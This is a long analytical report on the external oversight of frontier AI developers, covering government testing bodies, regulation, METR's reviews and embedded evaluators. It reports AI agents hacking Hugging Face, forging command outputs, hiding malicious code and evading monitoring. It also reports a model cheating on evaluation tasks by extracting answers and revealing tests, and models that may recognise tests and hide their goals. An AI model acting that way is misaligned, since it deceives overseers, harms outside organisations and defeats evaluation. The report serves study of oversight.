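The US centre also works through voluntary agreements. In May 2026 it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier partnerships that it had renegotiated. The agreements let it test models before and after release, sometimes in classified settings. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that developers frequently supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Having such versions removes one obstacle to measuring a model's abilities, although the testers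 still have to find the best way to elicit them.

In June President Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Officials finished a detailed testing framework by early August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found in September that officials had not published it, and that neither they nor the companies had to disclose the results or who had taken part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". Outsiders can't tell from this what the government tested or what it would have done about a bad result.

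The Semafor commentary *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends some of this secrecy. It argues that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, that most of the knowledge is in the private sector, and that the arrangement is mainly useful for giving the government advance notice of what is coming. If so, it makes sense to keep findings about cyber weapons confidential, but there is little reason to hide the procedure itself.

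Developers also provide public bodies with resources. *Budget Bytes*, a summary by the British technology trade association techUK, reports that a new national programme on AI and biological threats will get £165 million from the government and up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers could therefore supply more than half of the programme's resources, although the value of their contribution depends on what they charge for their own models, which the credits pay for. The programme is separate from the UK institute, and its job is to detect biological threats, not to check developers.

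### The Commission's legal powers

The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can send a developer a formal request for documents and information, stating the legal basis, purpose and deadline. It can fine a developer that ignores the request or gives a misleading answer. If the documents are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission suspects a serious risk across the EU, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts to evaluate it. The Commission can also require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market.

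Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €600 million for withholding a document. The office can also appoint outside experts instead of employing every specialist itself, provided it can find some who don't depend on the developer.

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that the power to demand documents is useful only to a regulator that already knows which company and which records to look at. Coglianese and colleagues were concerned about the same problem, which also slowed the government scientists at BP's headquarters. The UK institute has the opposite problem, because its staff may well know what to ask for but cannot require companies to provide it.

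### What the UK institute found for itself

The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Claude and Google's Gemini. In spring 2026 its testers got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours and obtained hacking advice. The institute passes such findings to the developer, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back. The testers are specialists, and an amateur would probably need much longer, but once someone has found a method that works, others may be able to copy it.

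These results are the best evidence that a small overseer can add something to a developer's own checks. OpenAI and Anthropic have large safety teams and had strong commercial reasons to find the weaknesses first. Yet Transformer reports that the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic published with Mythos and its sister model Fable, list several vulnerabilities the institute discovered. None of the documents credits the US centre with finding any, but it may have reported its findings privately, since some of its work is classified.

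For the 32-step attack, the institute uses a cyber range, a simulated network that a model can try to break into without harming anyone. A skilled human would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. In May 2026 The Star reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much faster. The test measures whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish, so it is more informative than a quiz about hacking. It is weaker evidence of how a model would do against a real company, which may have staff watching for intruders.

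The AI Security Institute has also compared closed models, which stay on the developer's computers, with *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. It found that two recent open-weight models from Chinese companies, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. So when testers find a dangerous ability in a new closed model, governments may have less than half a year to prepare before people can download a model with a similar ability. Developers can't cut off users who misuse a downloaded model.

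The institute needed Anthropic's cooperation to test Mythos, because the public could not use it, but it did not need a developer's permission to test the open-weight models. Released chatbots fall between these cases, because a tester can study one through an ordinary account but needs the developer's help to remove its safeguards or to see how the company trained it. The institute's published study of how chatbots change people's political opinions examined behaviour that an outsider can observe directly. An overseer can therefore do a fair amount of confirmatory analysis alone, but mostly on models that are already in use.

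The institute is also studying whether models recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. If they do, good test results would be weaker evidence of how they behave elsewhere. In late November, the institute's directors warned the prime minister in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The developers do not have this evidence either, so better access to their records would not provide it.

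### When others decide without the testers

The US centre's experts have had little influence on several decisions about the models they test. In 2026 the administration imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer reports that the centre had only a peripheral role in these decisions. Its staff seem to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, and its director was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. But White House officials and business leaders argued over the outcome largely without considering the tests.

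The administration also told the centre in June to stop publishing its reviews of models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing The Wall Street Journal, describes this as a pause while officials carried out the president's order. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official said this would bring them closer to decisions about AI. The move might do that, but it could also leave the centre's testers reporting to those with the most interest in a particular test result.

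The UK institute has no power to block a model either, but it appears to have more influence within its own government. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and Leung advised the previous prime minister on AI while helping to run the institute. That influence depends on personal connections and on ministers who want to listen.

The US centre's duties could conflict. It is the industry's main point of contact with the government, and it is supposed to both protect American technology from burdensome foreign regulation and test that technology for dangers. Some members of Congress have discussed moving it out of the Commerce Department, whose main mission is economic growth. A bill called the AI Security and Innovation Act would write the centre's role into law and raise its budget to $20 million. This would make the centre harder for an administration to sideline, though nobody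 would have to follow its advice.

### Models that stay inside the company

Developers often use a new model themselves before they release it, and may never release it. Kwon and Casper call this *internal deployment*. The model might write the company's software, run experiments or start training runs for the next model. Employees may use a version without the usual safeguards and give it access to systems customers can't reach. A mistake or a deliberate attack by such a model could do damage inside the company, or spread outside it, before any regulator knew the model existed.

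When a company sells a model, customers complain about it, researchers probe it and journalists write about it, so a regulator learns something even if the developer says nothing. None of this happens with a model that only employees use. The American testing framework doesn't solve the problem, because its 30-day period is measured back from a model's release. The UK institute has no legal right to know that an internal model exists.

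California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, both passed in 2025, go further than most laws in regulating how developers use their own models internally. They require large developers to assess the risk of catastrophe from this use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Developers must send the state confidential summaries of these assessments every quarter, and review the assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company. New York's law takes effect in January 2027.

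Neither law defines "extensively". A company could start with a few engineers trying a model, let more teams use it each week and eventually rely on it for most of its programming, without any clear date on which the duty began. The model may also change during this time. In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses a system in January, then keeps training it and connecting it to new tools throughout February. By March the system may be able to do much more, but if the company treats each change as minor, the state won't learn of them until the next quarterly summary.

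New York makes large developers register with the state and renew every two years, so officials will at least know which companies to watch. California has no such register. New York also requires companies to report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, though both require a report within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. California protects employees working on these risks who report concerns, and makes large developers set up an anonymous channel for them. New York's act does neither. California's protections may prove more valuable than New York's requirements, since the regulator at Hamaoka learned about the selected seismic data from an informant.

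In both states, officials receive a summary without the test results behind it and have no independent way to check it, which creates both information asymmetry and judgment dependence. A developer could mistakenly but in good faith describe an internal model as low-risk, and the state would have no data to detect the error.

The EU's rules may cover more internal models, although nobody has tested them in court. The AI Act applies to systems that a company puts into service "for own use", and Kwon and Casper think this should include most models that developers use for commercial work. But under the code of practice that accompanies the Act, a developer must give the AI Office a detailed report on a model only when it places the model on the market. For a purely internal model, the office mainly gets a general description of the company's safety procedures, and officials could ask for more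 only if they knew the model existed.

A state could learn much more by requiring developers to report any model that passes a set level of ability or computing power, even one that nobody outside the company uses. The state would still need staff who could understand the evaluation, and it would have to update the threshold regularly. Kwon and Casper also warn that a badly set threshold could burden ordinary research, since companies often test a model by using it in their work.

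### Who could audit a developer

Illinois will require audits starting in 2028, and California's auditor registry is meant to prepare for similar work. This creates demand for skilled people who work for neither the developers nor the government. An accountant or lawyer could check whether a company held the safety reviews it promised and kept the records. But judging the quality of a review takes someone who has tested frontier models, knows how attempts to draw out a model's abilities can go wrong, and can tell whether a poor result reflects a weak model or a badly designed test.

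People with experience testing frontier AI models mostly work for the developers, the government institutes and a small number of private evaluators. A register can list auditors and set conditions for them, but it can't create that experience. Suppose, for illustration, that six developers each needed ten technical auditors for half a year. That is equivalent to 30 people working full-time for a year, or about as many as the US centre seems to employ. If these auditors came from the same small group, the audits could leave government bodies with fewer experts than before.

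A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have the US centre license and oversee independent auditors. Every frontier developer would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. The bill would authorise $100 million for the centre. When Transformer described the bill, its sponsors had not yet introduced it, and it had lost most Democrats' support because it sought to override state laws.

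Licensing private auditors would make the centre responsible for checking their work. Such checking is a weak point in Britain's offshore system, where operators appoint and pay their own verifiers. To recognise a poor audit, the centre would need some staff at least as skilled as the auditors it licensed. Those auditors could pay more than the federal scale allows, and the centre's own testers would be the obvious people for them to hire.

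## METR's outside assessments: what access did and did not reveal

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is one of the few private evaluators with long experience of testing frontier models. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center and became a separate nonprofit at the end of 2023. Its founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI, where she checked programming models for unwanted behaviour before release, according to her METR staff profile (*Beth Barnes*). METR has no legal powers and sees only what developers agree to show it.

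Before 2025, Barnes joined an online discussion about whether AI companies wanted outside oversight but could find nobody able to provide it. She said that METR was short of people, but that companies' willingness to share access and information was "a bigger bottleneck than METR's capacity or expertise". She thought this was especially true of lighter work, such as reviewing a company's testing plans or placing a METR employee inside the company. The usual objection to separate overseers is instead that an outsider would struggle to judge what it was shown. In 2025 and 2026, developers showed METR much more than they usually show outsiders, which makes it possible to test her claim.

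### A time horizon of 11, 71 or 270 hours

METR's best-known evaluation estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this is not how long the model can keep running. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives the model more than 100 programming tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, and records how consistently it finishes each one. METR then works out how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer.

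In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where *h* is the time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls. Suppose a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks (invented figures). The curve through both points has b = 1 and h = 4 hours.

The result also depends on elicitation, which is how testers draw out a model's abilities. A model produces only text, so testers run it inside a *harness*, software that carries out its commands and returns the results. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026, OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up Codex, the company's own harness. It also gave METR access to the final model, to a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards, and to the model's raw *chain of thought*, the text in which it reasons before acting. OpenAI answered questions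 about the model and shared reports of it misbehaving inside the company.

Even with this access, METR could not get a usable figure, because the model kept cheating. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it planted code in its early submissions to reveal the tests its work had to pass. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had run in the same harness.

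METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). Excluding attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), with an upper bound of more than five years of full-time work. Counting those attempts as successes gave over 270 hours.

The invented model shows why scoring can make so much difference. Suppose it solved 20% of its attempts at 16-hour tasks honestly and cheated on another 40%. Counting the cheating as success raises its success rate on those tasks from 20% to 60% and its fitted time horizon from 4 hours to about 50, three times as long as any task in the test. None of the scoring rules is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure can understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to solve the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't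 do. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models and could not fully automate AI research. It based that conclusion on the long-term trend in AI and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, so its main conclusion depended partly on the company's own measurements.

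More access to the model would probably not have settled the figure, because METR already had the model's attempts and the reasoning behind them. METR needed long tasks that a model can't cheat on, or an agreed way to score tasks when it does cheat, and there is no sign that OpenAI had either. METR noticed that the wording of the instructions could affect how often models cheat, so better tasks should help.

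METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But access did matter for judging whether a later model that misbehaved less had improved or had learned to hide its misbehaviour. METR thought an ordinary pre-release test could not settle this, because doing so would take deep access to the company's internal systems.

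OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve what METR published. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion that depended on confidential information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### Anthropic's risk reports

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low risk of *sabotage*, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic asked METR to review the argument. The process was much like a safety case, except that METR could not stop Anthropic from using the models.

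METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a process lasting about ten weeks. METR read the full report as well as the public version, so it could confirm that Anthropic had marked its deletions accurately and had reasonable grounds for them. It also saw Anthropic's internal review and sample data from tests of the models' behaviour. METR then asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each item on a checklist of assumptions its assessment would depend on.

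Some of these assumptions concerned the chain of thought. If a developer penalises a model for writing about cheating, the model may learn to cheat without writing about it, which makes monitoring its reasoning less useful. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on these models' reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic had the relevant records all along, but it needed an outsider who knew what to ask to find the mistake.

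METR had to take other answers on trust. To rule out a large jump in ability, it needed Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into training Opus 4 than earlier models, but it could not verify them. It also relied on Anthropic's statement that no employee had reported a breach of the company's safety policy related to sabotage. METR wanted to check the checklist answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. It had interviewed only one by the time it published, and that employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's.

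METR admitted that its methods would fail if a developer tried to game the review. Chubu Electric did roughly that to Japan's nuclear regulator over its Hamaoka plant, and an informant exposed it rather than the regulator's examiners. In 2026, METR staff worked inside developers for weeks at a time, which may make some of the developers' answers easier to check.

METR agreed that the risk from both models was very low, but it disputed part of Anthropic's argument. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, so signs of a harmful goal would show up somewhere. METR replied that keeping quiet about a goal might not take complex reasoning, because training could make it a habit. The model might also learn to behave well only when it recognised a test, without writing that it had recognised one. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*.

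The same problem came up in March 2026, when METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the risk was very low but marks one of Anthropic's four main claims "Uncertain". This was the claim that the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. METR thought the model could probably tell that many of the test scenarios were artificial. METR also doubted that Anthropic's main evidence for the limits of the model's abilities, a small survey of Anthropic's own staff, would reliably catch a dangerous new ability.

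Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions during this review. Some answers settled METR's objections, while others had mixed effects. For example, Anthropic disclosed problems with the method of an experiment testing whether the model could complete suspicious side tasks without attracting attention, and said the model had probably done worse than reported. As a result, METR worried slightly less about the model but slightly more that Anthropic's other experiments contained unnoticed mistakes.

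METR also said it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A few weeks without a major incident is weak evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe, and METR had that evidence only because Anthropic released the model before the review was finished.

These disagreements did not end the arrangement. METR published three more reviews of sections of Anthropic's risk reports, in May, October and November 2026.

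### Three people and 1,300 transcripts

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Agents are models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves. OpenAI had been testing these agents' hacking ability and did not know at the time that they were attacking another company, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI later invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour.

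According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), OpenAI agreed on seven questions with the investigators and set the period, 26 June to 13 July. The investigators could not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. In the party system for air accidents, by contrast, the government investigator decides what to examine. METR took no payment, but accepted about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models.

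The first visit lasted two days, and OpenAI invited the team back twice, for six days in all. The team interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. Their main evidence was more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' reasoning and actions. They could not question the experimental model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had shut it down. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

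At first the team had far fewer transcripts, about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check whether this set was complete, the team took 100 random messages from the message board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the team could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check with around 300 such messages and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the agents' activity. It then searched for every agent that had used the message board and supplied a much larger set. With that set, the team traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them, and six more to an agent that had probably written them.

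This was good confirmatory analysis because it measured what was missing without relying on the company's word. In the larger set, the investigators also found at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, in which agents had replaced some of the results of their own commands with false ones. The forgeries they found were small and obvious, but they could not rule out more convincing ones.

Many of the transcripts contained several million *tokens*, the word fragments that models read and write. If each had only one million, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to finish one. Reading all 1,300 would take 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years.

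The team therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents under investigation. These assistants produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which were often hard to follow and did not always highlight the most important findings. One missed a large amount of data when drawing an early graph, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist.

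The assistants also tended to side with the agents they were reading about. One agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, but the assistant's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the team asked a second assistant to check, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the submission. Wijk and colleagues saw no evidence that the assistants lied to them, but weren't confident they would have caught a lie.

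The team could check some of this work against known answers. The transcripts did not show when each action happened, so the team used an AI-built method to estimate the times. When they tested it on about 139,000 known times that they had hidden from it, half the predictions were within about 12 seconds, though the method could be off by hours where records were sparse. They had no such test for a summary of an agent's motives. The team thought a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the AI assistants' errors, but that they could not have done the investigation in the time available without AI help.

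OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published account, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their decisions about edits.

Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong thought the team was too small and the scope too narrow. One argued that nobody should call the result independent, because OpenAI could refuse to invite the investigators back. OpenAI's choice of questions seems to have limited the investigation more seriously than its deletions did. The team could say a good deal about what the agents did, but the question of how training had led to that behavior, which OpenAI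 excluded, matters more for preventing a repeat.

### Was access the tighter limit?

These cases support Barnes where a company held the missing facts. The investigators at OpenAI needed the other transcripts, and more skill would not have made up for their absence. At Anthropic, METR could not check the figures for computing power without the underlying records. METR did have the expertise to see which answers needed checking, unlike many of the offshore inspectors in the Gulf of Mexico.

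Access that depends on goodwill also affects what an evaluator publishes. In early 2026, METR assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. None of the four could veto the public report, but each could drop out partway without the public finding out. METR admits in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, partly because it needs good relations with the companies. Readers can't tell how much this affected the report.

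Barnes' view fits the Hugging Face investigation less well, at least once OpenAI had supplied the larger set of records. The team barely had time to read the results of some searches, including one for agents that had tried to evade security monitoring. The three of them would have read more with extra people or another month. OpenAI decided how long they could stay, so lack of access made the shortage of people worse. But METR was also willing to work with incomplete records after the first visit in order to finish sooner.

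Money was probably not the main obstacle. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. That is nearly five times what the US government's testing centre had for 2026, although METR may spend the money over several years. Finding people is harder, since the developers and government institutes want to hire the same ones.

METR could not measure a reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol or tell whether Opus 4.6 behaved well because it recognised the tests. More records or staff would not by themselves have solved either problem. The developers could not answer these questions either, so the obstacle was not METR's position as an outsider. But the developers are better placed to look for answers. METR suggested testing how well models can tell a test from real use, preferably after training them to do it. An outsider can design that experiment,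 but if the model is closed, the developer has to run it or allow it.

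## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

During the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI and its visitors agreed on the questions, and OpenAI decided how many days the visitors could stay. An *embedded evaluator* is meant to have more freedom. This outside assessor works inside an AI company with access to its internal systems, much as a resident inspector works at a nuclear plant. If overseers know too little because they are far from the work, the obvious remedy is to move them closer while someone other than the company employs them.

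Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argued for placing evaluators inside AI companies in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Evaluators have usually tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo argues that a test at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development, and that it also comes too late for risks from internal deployment. Testing the model alone also cannot reveal risks that depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of a model in use.

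Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in a September 2026 essay that AI companies bring in outside evaluators, and Anthropic committed to doing so. On 12 September, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), and he promised the evaluators "employee-like access".

### What the companies agreed to

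Both companies had been used to more control over outside evaluators. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessors signed confidentiality agreements and that it reviewed and approved what they published. Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that when the companies began negotiating over embedded evaluators, both again sought significant control over publication because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic later became more open.

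On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require METR to remove narrowly defined kinds of information. METR can publicly question a removal without revealing the information removed.

Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture stay off limits to evaluators. The exclusion of architecture is the hardest to judge, because companies guard it as a trade secret but it also affects how much of a model's reasoning appears as text that a person can check.

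METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is setting up two lower tiers:

- Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report on this basis.
- Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge.

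The first evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued against such commercial ties in an open letter.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. METR and OpenAI have not yet agreed the scope of another assessment, which covers the company's monitoring.

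Apollo Research will send six people for four months to test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert the controls on them, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that people could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier joint work with OpenAI on some of the same problems.

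Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviours such as deception and manipulation. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms. The remaining organisation, Goodfire, studies the internal workings of models. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some. Zvi Mowshowitz, who discusses the agreements on his blog thezvi, thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work. That seems right, and although the work may be useful, it is not really oversight.

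| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six from METR | Six from Apollo, plus staff from METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Duration | Announced in October 2026; Reuters mentions no end date | Four months for Apollo; six weeks for Transluce, from early December |
| Systems open to them | Internal systems roughly equivalent to those its own risk assessors use | Selected models, code, data and monitoring records, depending on the assessment |
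| Employees they may speak to | Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with alignment colleagues | For Apollo, authorised employees whom OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest names |
| Who sets the questions | METR makes its own assessments of models, safety practices and risk management | Each assessor agrees a scope with OpenAI; METR sets its own priorities within one training run |
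| What they may publish | METR's findings, without prior approval | The assessors' own conclusions, but Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |
| What the company may redact | Narrow categories, including customer data, privileged information and architecture | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion; Apollo's terms forbid redacting a finding just because it is unfavourable |

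The details about employees come from two UA.News articles, *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* and *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relay TechCrunch reports.

### The dispute over "employee-like" access

Many AI safety researchers thought OpenAI's terms fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that the scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. She also pointed out that none could read Slack, the messaging system OpenAI's staff use, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. An employee without Slack who could speak only to approved colleagues would struggle to do their job.

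Transluce, one of the assessors, agrees about the level of access, calling its own "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its safety practices and commitments, which he considers an evaluator's main job. METR can, however, examine Anthropic's practices.

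OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. The lack of standards is a reason to start carefully, but Anthropic had none to follow either when it gave METR much broader access a month earlier.

The security risk is a better argument for OpenAI's caution. Every outsider with a company laptop gives hackers another way in, and evaluators have security weaknesses of their own. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. The risk could justify keeping evaluators away from a model's weights, the numbers someone would need to copy it, but it is a weaker reason for OpenAI to choose which employees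 evaluators can talk to.

The new agreements are still a clear improvement on OpenAI's 2025 terms. Apollo can now publish an unfavourable conclusion and explain how redactions affect it. Transluce will report what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It plans a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027, so readers should be able to compare the two assessments to see whether OpenAI has kept its promise.

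The ban on publishing results about internal-only models keeps some of the risks that embedded evaluators are best placed to study out of public reports. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could press the company to act on a bad result about an internal-only model, but the public would not learn of it from Transluce's report.

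### Talking to employees

An assessor with access to a company's files still has to know which ones to open. Employees can help by mentioning, for example, that a test gave odd results that nobody followed up, or that a team has stopped relying on a monitoring tool. Von Arx said that employees "tell you what you're missing". Japan's nuclear regulator needed this kind of help at Hamaoka, where examiners could not have found the discarded seismic data in the documents they had.

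OpenAI's rules make conversations with employees harder to use. Apollo may not publish information from them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring tool failed for a week, Apollo can look for a gap in the tool's records and publish what it finds. If it can't get those records, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the failure. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

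This rule helps keep mistakes and gossip out of a public report. But OpenAI also learns from a request for confirmation that somebody has talked, and if few people are on the approved list, managers may be able to guess who. An employee who is not on the list has even less privacy, because if they contact Apollo's team, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

Employees also have a recent reason to be careful. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said OpenAI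 told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing the company's intellectual property.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. Its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described, and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. OpenAI did not explain what they had done, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

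The dismissals could discourage employees from talking even if OpenAI's account is correct, because colleagues who don't know which rule the three broke may avoid conversations that the rules allow. An approved list could help a little, since employees on it have permission to talk. Written guidance on what staff may share would help more. Anthropic's encouragement to talk to METR is a better starting point, though it doesn't guarantee that employees will volunteer embarrassing information.

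### How much six people can read

"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects METR's six people to spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's documents, while also designing their own tests. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to regulators placing permanent examiners in large banks, but Krell replied that banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure.

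A rough calculation suggests that Apollo's team could easily miss rare bad behaviour when reading transcripts. Six people working 40 hours a week for 17 weeks have about 4,000 hours. If they spend half of this reading, and a transcript of a million tokens takes 50 hours, they can read about 40 transcripts. Suppose they choose these at random and always recognise bad behaviour. If the behaviour occurs in one transcript in ten, they have about a 99% chance (1 − 0.9⁴⁰) of seeing it at least once. The chance falls to 33% if it occurs in one in a hundred, and to 4% if it occurs in one in a thousand.

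A team this small could therefore measure a common fault reasonably well but would probably miss a rare one, which may be more dangerous. In practice, assessors will use software to search for suspicious passages instead of reading at random. That software will include AI assistants like those that made many mistakes in the Hugging Face investigation. With four months, the assessors will have more time to check these tools than the earlier team had in six days on site.

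Employees could save evaluators even more time. An engineer who tells them which week of training went wrong may cut the transcripts they need to read from thousands to a few dozen. Restrictions on talking with employees therefore slow a small team more than they would a large one.

### Whether assessors adopt the company's assumptions

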